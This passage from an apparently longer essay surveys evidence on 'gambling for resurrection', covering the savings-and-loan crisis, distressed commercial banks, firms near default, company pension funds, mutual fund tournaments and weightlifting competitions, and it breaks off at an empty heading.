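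The most important change was to the accounting for takeovers. A healthy thrift that acquired the $80,000 mortgage and the $100,000 deposit could record the missing $20,000 as "goodwill", an intangible asset. From July 1982 it could write off the goodwill over as long as 40 years, at $500 a year, while counting the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. Together, these entries would add $1,500 a year to its reported profit for the first ten years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's capital as regulators measured it. The Bank Board could act only on this measure, so its own rules had made it harder to close thrifts that had no real capital.

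Meanwhile, thrifts gained new ways to take risks. The laws of 1980 and 1982 let them lend property developers the full appraised value of a project. The 1980 law raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, so thrifts could attract larger insured deposits. In April 1982 the Bank Board dropped its requirement that federally chartered stock thrifts have at least 400 shareholders, which let a single developer own one. Under the capital rules, a new thrift with $2 million of its owners' money could have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year, making the owners' stake about 0.15% of assets.

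Construction loans suited a thrift that needed to look profitable. Suppose a developer wanted $1 million for two years at 12% interest, with a 4% fee. The thrift would lend $1.28 million, keep the extra $280,000 to pay itself the interest and the fee, and report the fee as income immediately. The developer owed no payments until the loan came due, so even a hopeless project could not miss one before then. If property prices rose, the thrift might share in the gains. If they fell, the developer often had no personal obligation to repay, and the deposit insurer would have to cover any losses the thrift could not.

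Between 1982 and 1985, the savings-and-loan industry's assets grew by 56%, more than twice as fast as those of commercial banks. The assets of Texas savings-and-loans grew by 117%. Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million in two years by offering about a percentage point more interest than banks on large deposits. It failed in March 1984. The FDIC thinks risky development loans were probably the main cause of failures after 1982, though newspapers liked to report on savings-and-loans that invested in casinos and windmill farms.

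| End of year | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets ($ billion) | Industry's tangible capital, as a share of assets | Insurer's reserves ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | 0.4 | 5.3% | 6.5 |
| 1982 | 415 | 220 | 0.5% | 6.3 |
| 1984 | 695 | 360 | 0.3% | 5.6 |
| 1986 | 672 | 343 | 1.2% | −6.3 |
| 1988 | 508 | 297 | 1.6% | −75.0 |

The officials who waited for interest rates to fall were partly right, because rates dropped sharply in 1983 and many traditional thrifts became profitable again. But insolvent thrifts still held 35% of the industry's assets, and the Bank Board let them grow along with the others. It began to restrict growth in late 1984, against opposition from the industry, the administration and some members of Congress. By then its insurer could not afford to close even the 71 thrifts that were insolvent under the most generous accounting rules. Within two years, 225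 were insolvent by that measure, largely because the economy of the Southwest had collapsed.

A serious clean-up started only in 1989. The final cost was about $160 billion, more than six times the estimate for early 1983, and taxpayers paid $132 billion of it. Gambling explains only part of the difference, which also includes losses from fraud, incompetence, and a fall in property prices that hurt careful lenders too.

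### Comparing insolvent and healthy thrifts

Solvent thrifts also grew, and regulators chartered nearly 500 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986, so the industry's growth does not show that insolvent thrifts were gambling. A better test is whether insolvent thrifts behaved differently from healthy ones. The FDIC describes a study by Elijah Brewer and Thomas Mondschean, which found that thrifts with less capital and riskier businesses paid more interest on deposits between 1987 and 1991. For deposits above the insurance limit, the extra interest could compensate savers for the risk of losing money. But weak thrifts also paid more on fully insured deposits, which the study attributed to insolvent thrifts bidding for money to gamble with.

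Insolvent thrifts may have offered high deposit rates just to keep their existing depositors once the public knew how bad the industry's condition was. The premiums they paid fell quickly after Congress gave regulators the money to close insolvent thrifts and pay off their most expensive deposits. High deposit rates therefore show that a thrift badly needed money, but not that it put the money into riskier loans.

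Evidence on loans is less direct. By June 1984, thrifts growing by more than 50% a year had 16.6% of their assets in commercial mortgages and land loans, compared with 7.4% for the whole industry in 1982 and 12.1% in 1985. But the fast growers included new thrifts as well as insolvent ones, and some of their owners may have been looting rather than gambling, as Akerlof and Romer argued. The crisis shows that insolvent institutions had the motive, money and permission to gamble, but it is much weaker evidence of how many did.

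### What distressed commercial banks did

In *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, a revision of their 2019 paper, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) studied moral hazard, the incentive to take risks when somebody else bears part of the cost. They used the quarterly reports of almost every American commercial bank, covering 15,915 banks from 1985 to 1994 and 8,131 from 2005 to 2014. Each period included a banking crisis. The sample excludes thrifts.

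They called a bank distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on two measures at once. The first is equity, the owners' stake, as a share of assets. The second is the Z-score, which compares a bank's cushion against losses with how much its earnings vary:

Z = (average return on assets + equity as a share of assets) / standard deviation of return on assets.

The average and the standard deviation come from the latest four quarters. If a bank has equity of 5% of assets and quarterly returns that average 0.1% with a standard deviation of 0.3%, its Z-score is (5 + 0.1)/0.3, or 17. To wipe out the bank's equity in a single quarter, its return would have to be 17 standard deviations below average. In the first period, the bottom tenth consisted of banks with equity below 6.03% and Z-scores below 17.8, so this bank would count as distressed.

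About 4% of observations in the first period and 3% in the second met both conditions. The definition picks out banks in serious trouble. About 2% of all banks failed within three years, and distress raised a bank's chance of failing by more than 20 percentage points.

The researchers then compared what happened to distressed banks over the next year with what happened to other banks at the same time.

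| | What gambling would predict | Distressed banks, 1985–1994 | Distressed banks, 2005–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | Falls or stays low | +0.8 percentage points | +0.8 percentage points |
| Total assets | Grow | −8.3% | Similar fall |
| Deposits | Grow | −9.3% | Similar fall |
| Interest rate on deposits | Rises | −0.026 percentage points | Similar fall |
| Common stock | No new issues | +1.9% | +2.7% |
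| Dividends | Continue | −25.5% | −30.5% |

An increase of 0.8 percentage points is large for banks whose equity averaged 4.3% of assets in the first period and 5.7% in the second. Distressed banks were losing about 7% of their equity each quarter. At that rate, a bank that did nothing would lose about a quarter of its equity in a year, so these banks had to act just to keep their position from getting worse. They closed branches, cut staff and made fewer loans. Many also received money from parent companies, their largest source of new equity.

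The improvement was smaller in the financial crisis that began in 2008. Between 2009 and 2011, distressed banks raised their equity ratios by only about 0.3 percentage points, or about 0.8 if they had received capital from the government's rescue programme. Their total assets fell by 10.2%, more than before, but most issued little new stock.

Measures of risk also improved. Z-scores more than doubled in the first period, and earnings became less variable in both periods. In the second period, distressed banks moved towards assets that regulators considered safer. Loans to the banks' own executives, a possible sign of looting, fell.

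The risk measures are less convincing than the figures on growth and capital. A single terrible quarter can put a bank's Z-score in the bottom tenth, and a year later that quarter has dropped out of the calculation, so some of the improvement is probably automatic. Risky loans can also look safe at first. A thrift with many new construction loans would have reported steady income and few missed payments until the loans fell due. But it would also have been growing fast and bidding for deposits, and the distressed banks on average did neither. A bank could still have gambled by shrinking overall while moving its remaining money into loans whose extra risk did not show in its accounts.

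A test of changes over a full year misses banks that fail during that year. If the gamblers failed fastest, distressed banks as a group would look more cautious than they were. Ben-David and colleagues therefore repeated the test over a single quarter and found similar results. They also looked separately at distressed banks that later failed. These banks also reduced their assets, deposits and staff, but their equity ratios still fell because they had large losses and most did not raise new equity. In the first period, however, they paid higher deposit rates than distressed banks that survived, which is similar to the pattern among insolvent thrifts.

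### Gambling in smaller groups

Other studies have found risk-taking among particular groups of banks. According to Ben-David and colleagues, Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen found that American banks whose share prices had slumped tended to move into riskier assets. Baldursson and Portes reported that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their owners and other large borrowers after markets became turbulent in August 2007. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap studied Italian banks whose profits had dropped sharply. About a third recovered, and these were the ones that had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. But American banks that lost money when oil prices fell in 2014 reduced their debts, and insurers that suffered in the 2008 crisis reduced their risks.

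Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers identify distress. Share prices can fall long before a bank's accounts show a loss. When Ben-David and colleagues used the market value of equity instead of its book value, distressed banks no longer increased their capital by a statistically significant amount. The market measure classified a large fraction of banks as distressed during the crisis, so it may have included some sound ones. Still, the evidence for caution is weaker for banks in distress by market value than for those in distress by book value.

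The most recent case began in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply and banks' bonds and fixed-rate loans lost value, much as thrifts' mortgages had. A bank can protect itself, or hedge, with an interest rate swap, a contract that pays it more when rates rise. *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) found that swaps covered only about 6% of the banking system's assets before the increase, and then tracked what banks did as their losses grew.

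Silicon Valley Bank had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 but only 0.4% a year later, and it failed in March 2023. The hedges had gained value as interest rates rose, so selling them let the bank record a profit. Selling them also raised the duration of its assets from 3.7 to 5.6, meaning that a one-percentage-point rise in rates would reduce their value by roughly 5.6% instead of 3.7%.

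A hypothetical bank with assets of 100 and equity of 8 shows why owners might like the change. Interest rates are equally likely to rise or fall by two percentage points. With a duration of 3.7, the assets gain or lose 7.4, leaving the owners with 15.4 or 0.6, an average of 8. With a duration of 5.6, the assets gain or lose 11.2, leaving the owners with 19.2 or nothing, an average of 9.6. If rates rise, creditors or the insurer bear the remaining loss of 3.2.

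Silicon Valley Bank was an extreme case, but other banks also reduced their hedges in 2022. Among publicly traded banks that disclosed their hedges, the 25% with the largest reductions cut them by an amount equal to about 3% of their total assets, or 30% of their securities. Banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits, which made them most vulnerable to a run, were more likely to sell or close hedges. The average bank that disclosed its hedges increased them from 5.4% of assets to 6.5%, so the average alone would wrongly suggest that banks in general became more careful.

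The researchers were more cautious about the motive in the paper that replaced this one, *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Its title no longer mentions gambling, and they only "speculate" that some vulnerable banks were gambling for resurrection. A manager who wanted to report a good year, or who sincerely believed that rates had peaked, would have sold the same hedges. The results also depend on how one measures a bank's exposure. In the 2023 version, banks whose assets stood to lose most slightly increased their use of swaps. In the later one, banks with more long-term securities reduced their use of swaps more than other banks did.

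A bank can also gamble by failing to protect itself against risks it already carries. In Granja and colleagues' model, owners with limited liability may refuse to hedge or add capital even though their bank could fail in a run, because protection costs them money now and creditors would bear much of the loss. Such a bank's accounts show no new risky investment. Some distressed banks did raise capital between 1985 and 2014, but many of the vulnerable banks of 2022 had not yet reported losses that would pressure them to do so.

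### Why most distressed banks were careful

The simplest explanation that fits the evidence is that a few banks gambled and most did not. Suppose one distressed bank in ten increased its assets by 50% and the other nine cut theirs by 15%. Average assets would fall by 8.5%, about as much as in the first period studied by Ben-David and colleagues, who accept that some distressed banks probably took more risk. A small group can also account for much of the damage. In Texas, a few small thrifts produced most of the industry's rapid growth, and in 1987 the state's unprofitable thrifts made 62% of the losses of unprofitable thrifts nationwide.

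Distressed commercial banks also had more to lose than insolvent thrifts, because their average equity was low but still positive, at least in their accounts. Owners have a stronger incentive to gamble once their stake is gone, so a study of banks with 4% equity does not show how the same banks would behave with −4%.

Managers may also be cautious to protect their careers, and banks to protect the value of their franchise, but these explanations are difficult to test. If managers' caution were the main reason, public banks, which usually have more diversified shareholders, should behave more recklessly than private banks, where managers are more often in control. Ben-David and colleagues found little difference. Distressed public banks increased their capital somewhat less than private ones in the first period and by about the same amount in the second.

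Distressed banks seem to have shrunk because they were making fewer loans and wanted less money, rather than because depositors withdrew theirs. A bank trying to keep its depositors would normally raise its interest rates, but distressed banks on average lowered theirs slightly.

Supervision probably explains part of the contrast between thrifts and banks. In 1984 the Bank Board paid its average examiner $24,775, while the FDIC paid $32,505. The Bank Board had also moved its southwestern office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Examinations in the region then fell by a third, just as its thrifts were growing fastest. The FDIC supervised mutual savings banks, which had also lent at fixed rates and lost money when rates rose. It had enough money to close the worst of them, and it restricted the growth of those it gave more time. Some later failed because of bad investments, but at a small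 fraction of the cost of the thrift failures.

The savings banks' mutual ownership may also have helped, because a mutual institution has no shareholders to collect the gains from a successful gamble. Most thrifts were mutual in 1980 too, but by 1986 shareholder-owned thrifts held 64% of the industry's assets.

### Prompt corrective action

In 1991 Congress tried to prevent a repeat of the crisis with the FDIC Improvement Act. Its rule of prompt corrective action requires supervisors to intervene in stages as a bank's capital falls, which gives them less freedom to wait in the hope that the bank recovers. An undercapitalized bank cannot pay dividends or take deposits through brokers, and must have a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have to close it or take it over within 90 days.

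The early stages matter because the incentive to gamble appears well before insolvency. The bank in the first example owed 100, and its owners began to prefer the property venture when its assets fell below about 110. Its equity would fall to 2% only when its assets fell to about 102. Between those two asset levels, a ban on brokered deposits limits the money available for a gamble, and a ban on dividends stops the owners from withdrawing money they would lose if the bank failed.

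Ben-David and colleagues found some evidence that the law worked. Before 1991, distressed banks were already raising their equity ratios by 0.6 to 1 percentage points a year compared with other banks, and afterwards the increase was more than 50% larger. But the difference had disappeared by 2005, although the law was still in force. Distressed banks in the second period were also just as careful when the researchers excluded those already under the law's restrictions, so formal restrictions cannot explain most of the caution. The threat of restrictions might explain more, since a bank above the threshold has a reason to reduce its risks before it gets there. Supervisors could also put pressure on weak banks long before 1991.

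The rule also depends on how banks measure their capital, the same weakness that kept insolvent thrifts open in the 1980s. Under current accounting rules, a bank can record a bond at cost, whatever its market price, if it says it will hold the bond until the borrower repays it. In 2021 and 2022, American banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into this category, and Granja and colleagues estimate that the banks avoided recording $175 billion in losses by doing so. Among banks that got less than 20% of their funding from uninsured deposits, fewer than one in fifty made this change, compared with more than one in ten of those that got over half. Banks with both state and national supervisors were also more likely to do it, and earlier research had found that state supervisors enforced the rules less strictly.

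## Firms near bankruptcy

Industrial firms borrow mostly from banks and bondholders, whose loans have no public insurance. These lenders lose money if the firm gambles and fails, so unlike insured depositors, they have a reason to monitor it. Studies disagree about whether these firms turn to riskier projects as they approach default, and much of the disagreement seems to depend on what the lenders could observe and prevent.

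Firms close to default tend to become riskier, but this alone doesn't show that the threat of default makes them gamble. Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2018), in *In the Path of the Storm*, found that the 40% of American firms closest to default moved into riskier lines of business over the next five years, while the rest did not. They also found that firms whose risk had already risen moved closer to default afterwards. Earlier gambling may therefore have brought some firms close to default, and a shrinking market could cause both.

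### Investment in uncertain times

Eisdorfer (2008) looked for risk-shifting in the timing of investment. Uncertainty normally gives a firm a reason to wait. Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth either 130 or 90, with equal probability. Investing now earns 10 on average. Waiting a year would reveal the value but cost the firm 15 in lost income if it then invested, so waiting earns 7.5 on average and the firm should invest now. If the possible values are 150 and 70 instead, investing now still earns 10 on average, but waiting earns 17.5, so the firm should wait.

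Now suppose the firm has only 100 in cash and owes 110. If it waits, its lenders will close it and the owners will get nothing. If it invests now, the owners get either 20 or nothing in the first case, and either 40 or nothing in the second. The extra uncertainty doubles their average payoff from 10 to 20, so it could make a distressed firm invest sooner.

Eisdorfer's results fit this reasoning. As Aretz and colleagues summarize them, distressed firms invested more when volatility across the economy was high, while healthy firms invested less. In a 2013 follow-up paper, the same three researchers found that the extra investment came from firms whose distress outsiders had not yet identified, such as those still meeting the terms of their loans.

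A single firm barely affects economy-wide volatility, which makes reverse causation less likely. But the test measures how much firms invested, not how risky their projects were. Volatile periods are also often recessions, which may affect weak and strong firms differently for other reasons.

### Firms hit by hurricanes

Aretz and colleagues used hurricanes to separate cause from correlation, because hurricanes make default more likely and their paths are almost impossible to predict. They compared 178 American firms in counties hit by hurricanes with 7,331 matched observations of firms elsewhere, using accounts from 1991 to 2011. The average estimated probability of default within a year rose from 7.5% just before the storm to 14.3% nine months later among firms in the affected counties, and from 6.3% to 8.3% among the matched firms.

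The researchers treated each firm as a portfolio of businesses in different industries. They estimated each industry's risk from the share prices of firms that operated only in that industry, and kept that estimate fixed, so a firm's measured risk could change only if the relative sizes of its businesses changed. For instance, Halliburton's measured risk rose from 27% to 36% in 2007, when it sold other businesses to concentrate on oil and gas services. Halliburton was healthy at the time, so this was not a gamble for resurrection.

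They called a firm moderately distressed if its default risk before the storm was between the 60th and 90th percentiles, and highly distressed if it was above the 90th.

| Distress before the storm | Change in risk, firms hit (percentage points) | Change attributed to distress (percentage points) | Later failures, firms hit | Later failures, firms not hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | +1.2 | +0.9 | 35% | 23% |
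| High | −0.3 | −0.7 | 29% | 33% |

The second column of figures comes from a triple comparison. Among firms hit by a hurricane, risk rose by 0.92 points more for moderately distressed firms than for healthy ones. Among firms that were not hit, the difference was 0.04 points. Subtracting the second difference from the first removes effects that storms have on all firms, and leaves 0.88 points.

An increase of about one point is small for firms whose risk averaged 28.5% before the storm. But firms seldom change their mix of businesses much, and these increases were larger than 90% of the changes in the full sample. When the researchers reassigned the hurricanes at random 10,000 times, only 3.3% of the trials produced a more extreme result for moderately distressed firms in the main regression. For highly distressed firms, 26.7% did, so the apparent fall in their risk may be due to chance.

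The moderately distressed firms became riskier by closing safer businesses in industries with better growth prospects. They seem to have accepted a lower average return as well as more risk, which fits the definition of gambling for resurrection better than more risk alone would. Their failure rate between the third and tenth years after the hurricane was 12 percentage points higher than that of similar firms elsewhere. Lasting hurricane damage could have caused some of the extra failures, although highly distressed firms did not fail more often after a hurricane.

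The sample includes only firms with complete accounts for two years after the storm, so it leaves out those that failed quickly. As in the bank studies, this could make the worst-off firms look more careful than they were.

Aretz and colleagues attribute the caution of highly distressed firms to their creditors. A loan agreement can include conditions called covenants, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. If a firm breaches a covenant, its lender can usually demand early repayment, or waive that right in return for more influence over how the firm invests. In the two years before the storm, 52% of highly distressed firms had breached a covenant, compared with 18% of moderately distressed firms.

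The researchers then divided the moderately distressed firms by whether they had breached a loan covenant. Those that had kept their covenants increased their risk by 1.0 points relative to the comparison firms, while those that had breached one reduced it by 2.2. Highly distressed firms may therefore have had plenty of incentive to gamble but no opportunity. However, there were too few of them to divide this way, and firms that breach covenants may differ from those that don't in ways other than their lenders' influence. Another possible reason for not gambling is that a safe success could still save the firm, as in Kazemi Manesh's one-period model of a bank.

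### Firms that became more careful

*How Costly is Financial (not Economic) Distress?* (Andrade and Kaplan, 1997) examines 31 firms that became distressed because of debt from buyouts and similar deals in the late 1980s, not because their businesses were failing. The firms made unexpected cuts in capital spending, sold assets they would rather have kept, and took too long to restructure. According to Gilje's later review of the evidence, Andrade and Kaplan found no sign of large or unusually risky investments or acquisitions.

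The published version of *How Costly is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?* estimated the cost of distress at 10–20% of a firm's value, after adjusting changes in value for market or industry performance. Its sample was small and made up of fundamentally sound businesses, so it is a poor guide to firms with no future. The owners of a sound business can save it by reducing its debts, so they have less need to gamble. The firms' delay in restructuring is harder to interpret, since managers may have been hoping for a recovery or protecting their jobs.

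Distress also affects firms in ways that have little to do with risk-shifting. In *Evidence on the Importance of Market Competition in Distress Propagation*, Dou, Johnson and Wu (2025) found that when natural disasters pushed firms towards distress, those firms cut their profit margins, and so did competitors outside the disaster area. This suggests that distress makes competition fiercer, but lower margins alone do not make a firm's results more variable.

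Oil and gas companies offer a more direct test, because their accounts separate spending on risky wells from spending on safer ones. An exploratory well looks for a new field or reservoir, while a development well drills into a reservoir known to be productive. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2015) uses these accounts to study 184 American producers from 1997 to 2010. Among these producers, 26.4% of exploratory wells were unsuccessful, compared with 4.3% of development wells.

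Exploration would also make a good gamble for resurrection. Drilling a well takes one to a few months, so a discovery could save a company before its debts fell due, whereas a research project might take years. In 27% of annual accounts, the oil and gas that companies found was worth less than they had spent on exploration, and in 13% it was worth ten times what they had spent.

The average company devoted 32% of its investment to exploration and unproven land. Gilje found that this share was about 7 percentage points lower when a company was in the most indebted quarter of the sample, and about 8 points lower in the year before bankruptcy. The bankruptcy figure is based on only 16 cases. Safer investment could also be a cause of high debt rather than a result, since a company planning safer projects might feel able to borrow more.

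The price collapses of 1998 and 2008 helped rule this out. In January 2008, futures markets put the December price of oil at $94 a barrel and of gas at $9.00 per million British thermal units. The actual prices were $41 and $5.94. Oil fell further below its futures price than gas did, so two companies with the same debts could end up in very different financial positions depending on their mix of oil and gas reserves.

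Gilje matched companies by their debts before each collapse and compared their investments before and after it. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% for the companies hit harder, and from 4% to 18% for the others. The companies hit harder cut the exploratory share of their investment by about 24 percentage points relative to the others. Total investment was similar in the two groups, so lack of money does not explain the difference.

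Gilje found no such divergence around 2001 or 2005, when there had been no comparable price shock. In other years, changes in the value of a company's existing reserves also did not affect how it divided its drilling. These checks make it less likely that the harder-hit companies had run out of good places to explore. But the 24-point estimate is several times larger than estimates based on ordinary differences in debt, so it is more reliable evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

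### Company pension funds

A company pension fund is more like the insured bank. Under a defined-benefit plan, a company promises its workers fixed pensions and invests money to pay for them. *Managerial Risk Taking Incentives and Corporate Pension Policy* (Anantharaman and Lee, 2014) explains that the workers' claims are similar to those of lenders. In the United States, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a public insurer, covers much of the fund's shortfall if the company goes bankrupt.

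A failing company could therefore put its pension fund into shares. If they rose, the company would owe less, and if they fell, the insurer would pay. Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found the reverse among American firms. Firms with weak credit ratings and poorly funded plans held more of their pension assets in government debt and cash, while stronger firms with well-funded plans held more in shares. Individual firms also moved towards safer assets as their finances weakened, so the pattern does not just reflect permanent differences between cautious and reckless companies. But credit ratings do not change at random, so the comparison is less reliable than one based on a hurricane or a price collapse.

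Rauh concluded that firms cared much more about avoiding costly distress than about shifting risk. If a weak company's pension fund loses money, the company may have to top up the fund with cash it needs to stay in business. Li, Yao and Ying (2024) cite two other studies that found less pension risk at firms closer to bankruptcy. They add that company pension funds were already investing aggressively in the 1950s and 1960s, before the public insurer existed, so risky investments alone are not evidence that a firm is exploiting the insurance.

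*Risk shifting in pension investment* argues that a company has an incentive to take risks at the pension insurer's expense only when it is in distress and its plan is severely underfunded. A healthy company would have to make up any shortfall itself, and a well-funded plan has no shortfall to leave to the insurer. The paper examined firms' pension investments and terminated plans, and found signs of risk-shifting where both conditions held. The effect was weaker in the United Kingdom, where companies with riskier plans pay higher insurance premiums.

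### What holds firms back

The oil companies that Gilje studied had loans with financial covenants, such as limits on debt, which they could breach after a run of failed wells. None of the covenants prohibited exploration itself. The reduction in exploration was concentrated in companies with more or stricter covenants, and in those that relied more on bank loans or short-term debt. Companies were not randomly assigned these kinds of debt, so the pattern may partly reflect other differences between them. But anyone who attributes the reduction only to worse drilling prospects would have to explain why companies with stricter loans cut back more.

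Lenders also restrict risk directly. An oil producer can hedge by agreeing in advance on a price for its future output. *Debt Financing and Risk Management* (Babenko and Tserlukevich, 2020) reports that 53.6% of outstanding loan agreements with American oil and gas producers required a minimum amount of hedging. Companies also hedged more when the fracking boom led them to borrow more.

These restraints are weaker when lenders cannot see the risk. Chen and Duchin (2019), in *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Risk-Shift?*, followed 122 oil and gas firms through the price fall that began in 2014. Like Gilje, they found no increase in risky drilling among heavily indebted firms. But firms with large short-term liabilities bought more corporate bonds, shares and mortgage-backed securities. These assets are easy to buy and sell, can pay off quickly, and often appear in a company's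 accounts as part of its cash holdings.

Between 2013 and 2016, risky financial assets rose from 21% to 33% of these firms' financial investments. The share rose from 27% to 46% among those with few physical assets to offer as collateral, and from 26% to 45% among those that had not hedged against lower oil prices. These holdings were still small relative to the whole firm, rising from 2.2% to 4.8% of total assets. Even if they had doubled in value, the gain would have been less than 5% of the firm's assets, which could rescue only a firm very close to solvency.

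Chen and Duchin also found that short-term debt encouraged risk-taking, whereas in Gilje's sample it was associated with caution. Both effects are plausible. If a loan expires in six months, the lender can refuse to renew it if the borrower starts drilling speculative wells. But the borrower also has a reason to try something that might pay off before then, provided the lender does not notice.

Like bank managers, managers of other firms may also avoid risk to protect their careers. Gilje cites a laboratory experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which people shifted less risk when they had an audience or a reputation to protect. Firms that expect to borrow again also need a good reputation with lenders. Jensen and Meckling acknowledged in 1976 that a manager's need for future capital would increase the benefits of "sainthood".

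Owners can do better by keeping a firm in business than by gambling, even when its debts exceed its assets. In the earlier bank example, the property venture was worth 6 on average to owners who would otherwise get nothing. Suppose an industrial firm could enter the same venture, but its lender will give it another year if it behaves carefully. Its ordinary business would then have an even chance of recovering enough to leave the owners with 16. Waiting is worth 8 on average to them, so they should refuse the venture.

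### Which firms gamble

The evidence suggests that distressed firms are more likely to gamble if their lenders have not yet taken control or cannot see the risk, if a quick bet is available, and if someone else will bear much of the loss without charging for it in advance. They are more likely to be careful if lenders can intervene, managers fear for their careers, or the business would be worth saving without a gamble.

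Changes in the law give some of the better evidence that control matters. Aretz and colleagues describe how Becker and Strömberg studied an American legal change that required managers of distressed firms to consider creditors' interests. Distressed firms became less volatile after the change, but so did healthy firms, which suggests that something besides the new duty may have contributed. Favara and colleagues found that bankruptcy reforms that reduced the incentive to shift risk made distressed firms' shares less volatile relative to those of healthy firms.

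Owners also have less reason to gamble if they must share the gains. Li, Lockwood and Miao, in *Risk-shifting, equity risk, and the distress puzzle*, found that distressed firms tended to invest too much and destroy value, especially if they had no convertible debt. Holders of convertible debt can exchange it for shares, so they would take part of the gain from a successful gamble. But overinvestment could have other causes, such as managers who like running large companies.

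The best-documented restraint on firms is a creditor with the legal power to intervene, and states have no equivalent. Officials could still be cautious to protect their careers and a functioning economy. In the hurricane study, the firms that took more risk were in moderate trouble and still free to choose, which suggests that the most desperate actor is not always the most dangerous.

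## Trailing contestants: fund managers, athletes and laboratory subjects

Creditors can stop a distressed firm from gambling, which makes it hard to tell what its managers would have done if left alone. Contestants such as fund managers, weightlifters and volunteers in experiments usually have more freedom to choose how much risk to take once they see who is ahead. Researchers can also compare leaders and laggards under the same rules.

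### Mutual funds at mid-year

A mutual fund manager invests the pooled money of many investors. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) treats each calendar year as a contest between these managers. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a strategy+business article by two of the same researchers, describes a typical contract. A manager who finishes in the top quarter of similar funds gets a bonus equal to her base salary, one in the next quarter gets half as much, and one below the median gets no bonus. A manager just below the median in July therefore has little to lose by taking more risk, although she might be fired if the result is disastrous. The fund company has a similar incentive, because it charges a percentage of the assets it manages, and investors put new money into winning funds without withdrawing much from losing ones. If the gamble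 fails, the investors bear most of the loss.

The researchers followed 334 growth funds from 1980 to 1991. They split the funds at the median twice, first by returns up to mid-year and then by how much volatility changed in the second half. If a fund's rank had no effect on its later risk, about a quarter of the funds would fall into each of the four groups. Instead, the mid-year losers tended to increase their volatility more than the winners did, and the pattern was stronger in the later years of the study.

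Volatility is an indirect measure of what a manager decided. *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1997) looked at the shares that funds owned in September and December. It first estimated how new investment in a fund depended on the fund's returns, to work out when a fund would gain from taking more risk and when from taking less. Towards the end of the year, funds changed their holdings in line with these incentives.

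Later work made the volatility results less certain. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that they disappeared when he measured volatility from daily instead of monthly returns. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, pointed out that they could appear even if no manager changed anything. If the market rises in the first half of the year, funds that happen to be unusually volatile during that period will probably be among the winners at mid-year. When their volatility returns to normal, the winners seem to have become more cautious than the losers. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that trailing managers increased their risk.

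It is also possible that losing managers take more risk than winning ones only because the winners cut back. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton model this in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, where all managers take as much risk as they can from the start and only a leader with a large enough lead later reduces it. They report strong support for the model among funds with similar investment styles. If they are right, narrowing the gap would make the leader take more risk without making the laggards take less. Hedge funds don't fit either account well. In *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, the funds with the worst mid-year returns increased their volatility most, but the best performers increased theirs too.

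According to *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives*, before 2000 poorly performing mutual funds took more risk near the end of the year, but afterwards they did not. Managers shifted risk less when the relationship between returns and new investment became less convex, meaning that a very good year brought in less extra money. Managers who were gambling for resurrection would be expected to take less risk as the reward for a late recovery shrank. Managers who gambled only because they hated being behind would have had no reason to stop, although the industry also changed in other ways after 2000.

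### Weightlifters behind the leaders

Weightlifting provides a cleaner measure of risk, because athletes must announce the weight they will attempt. Each lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the score is the sum of the best successful attempt at each. An attempt at a heavier weight can add more to the score but is more likely to fail. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006.

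Better athletes both rank higher and lift more, so simply comparing leaders with laggards would be misleading. The researchers instead compared each athlete's choices at different points in the same competition. They could do this because a lifter's best and worst positions during a competition were, on average, 6.4 places apart.

Lifters chose the lightest weights, relative to their ability, when they were in first place. The extra weight they attempted rose with each place down to sixth, then declined, and from about seventeenth place it was no different from a leader's. In sixth place they announced at least 1.8 kg more than in first, about half the usual increase between attempts. Genakos and Pagliero calculate that heavier announcements generally made the outcome worse for a lifter who disliked risk and cared only about the weight lifted.

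The prizes explain much of the pattern. The largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second, and between third and fourth. A leader can only lose from a change in the ranking, while a lifter in fourth place is just short of a medal. Lifters also announced 1.2 kg more when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the distances were reversed. The decline after sixth place fits the earlier contest example, where a gamble was most useful at a moderate deficit and nearly useless at a very large one.

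Trailing lifters may also announce heavier weights because they expect to lift better, but this cannot be the whole explanation. In the same study, lifters in sixth place were at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed with a given weight than the same lifters in first place, perhaps because they were under less pressure. An extra kilogram reduces the chance of success by only about 1.2 points, so an extra 1.8 kg reduces it by about 2. But success rates kept improving further down the ranking, whereas the extra weight peaked at sixth place and then disappeared.

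Being chased can also encourage risk. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) found that lifters in amateur bench-press competitions, which offer no prize money, attempted heavier weights both when they could overtake somebody above them and when somebody below threatened their position. They succeeded less often when trying to move up, especially on the last attempt. However, *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, an analysis of contests between professional teams, found no support for the prediction that the side behind after the first stage takes more risk in the second.

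### A race between speed and safety

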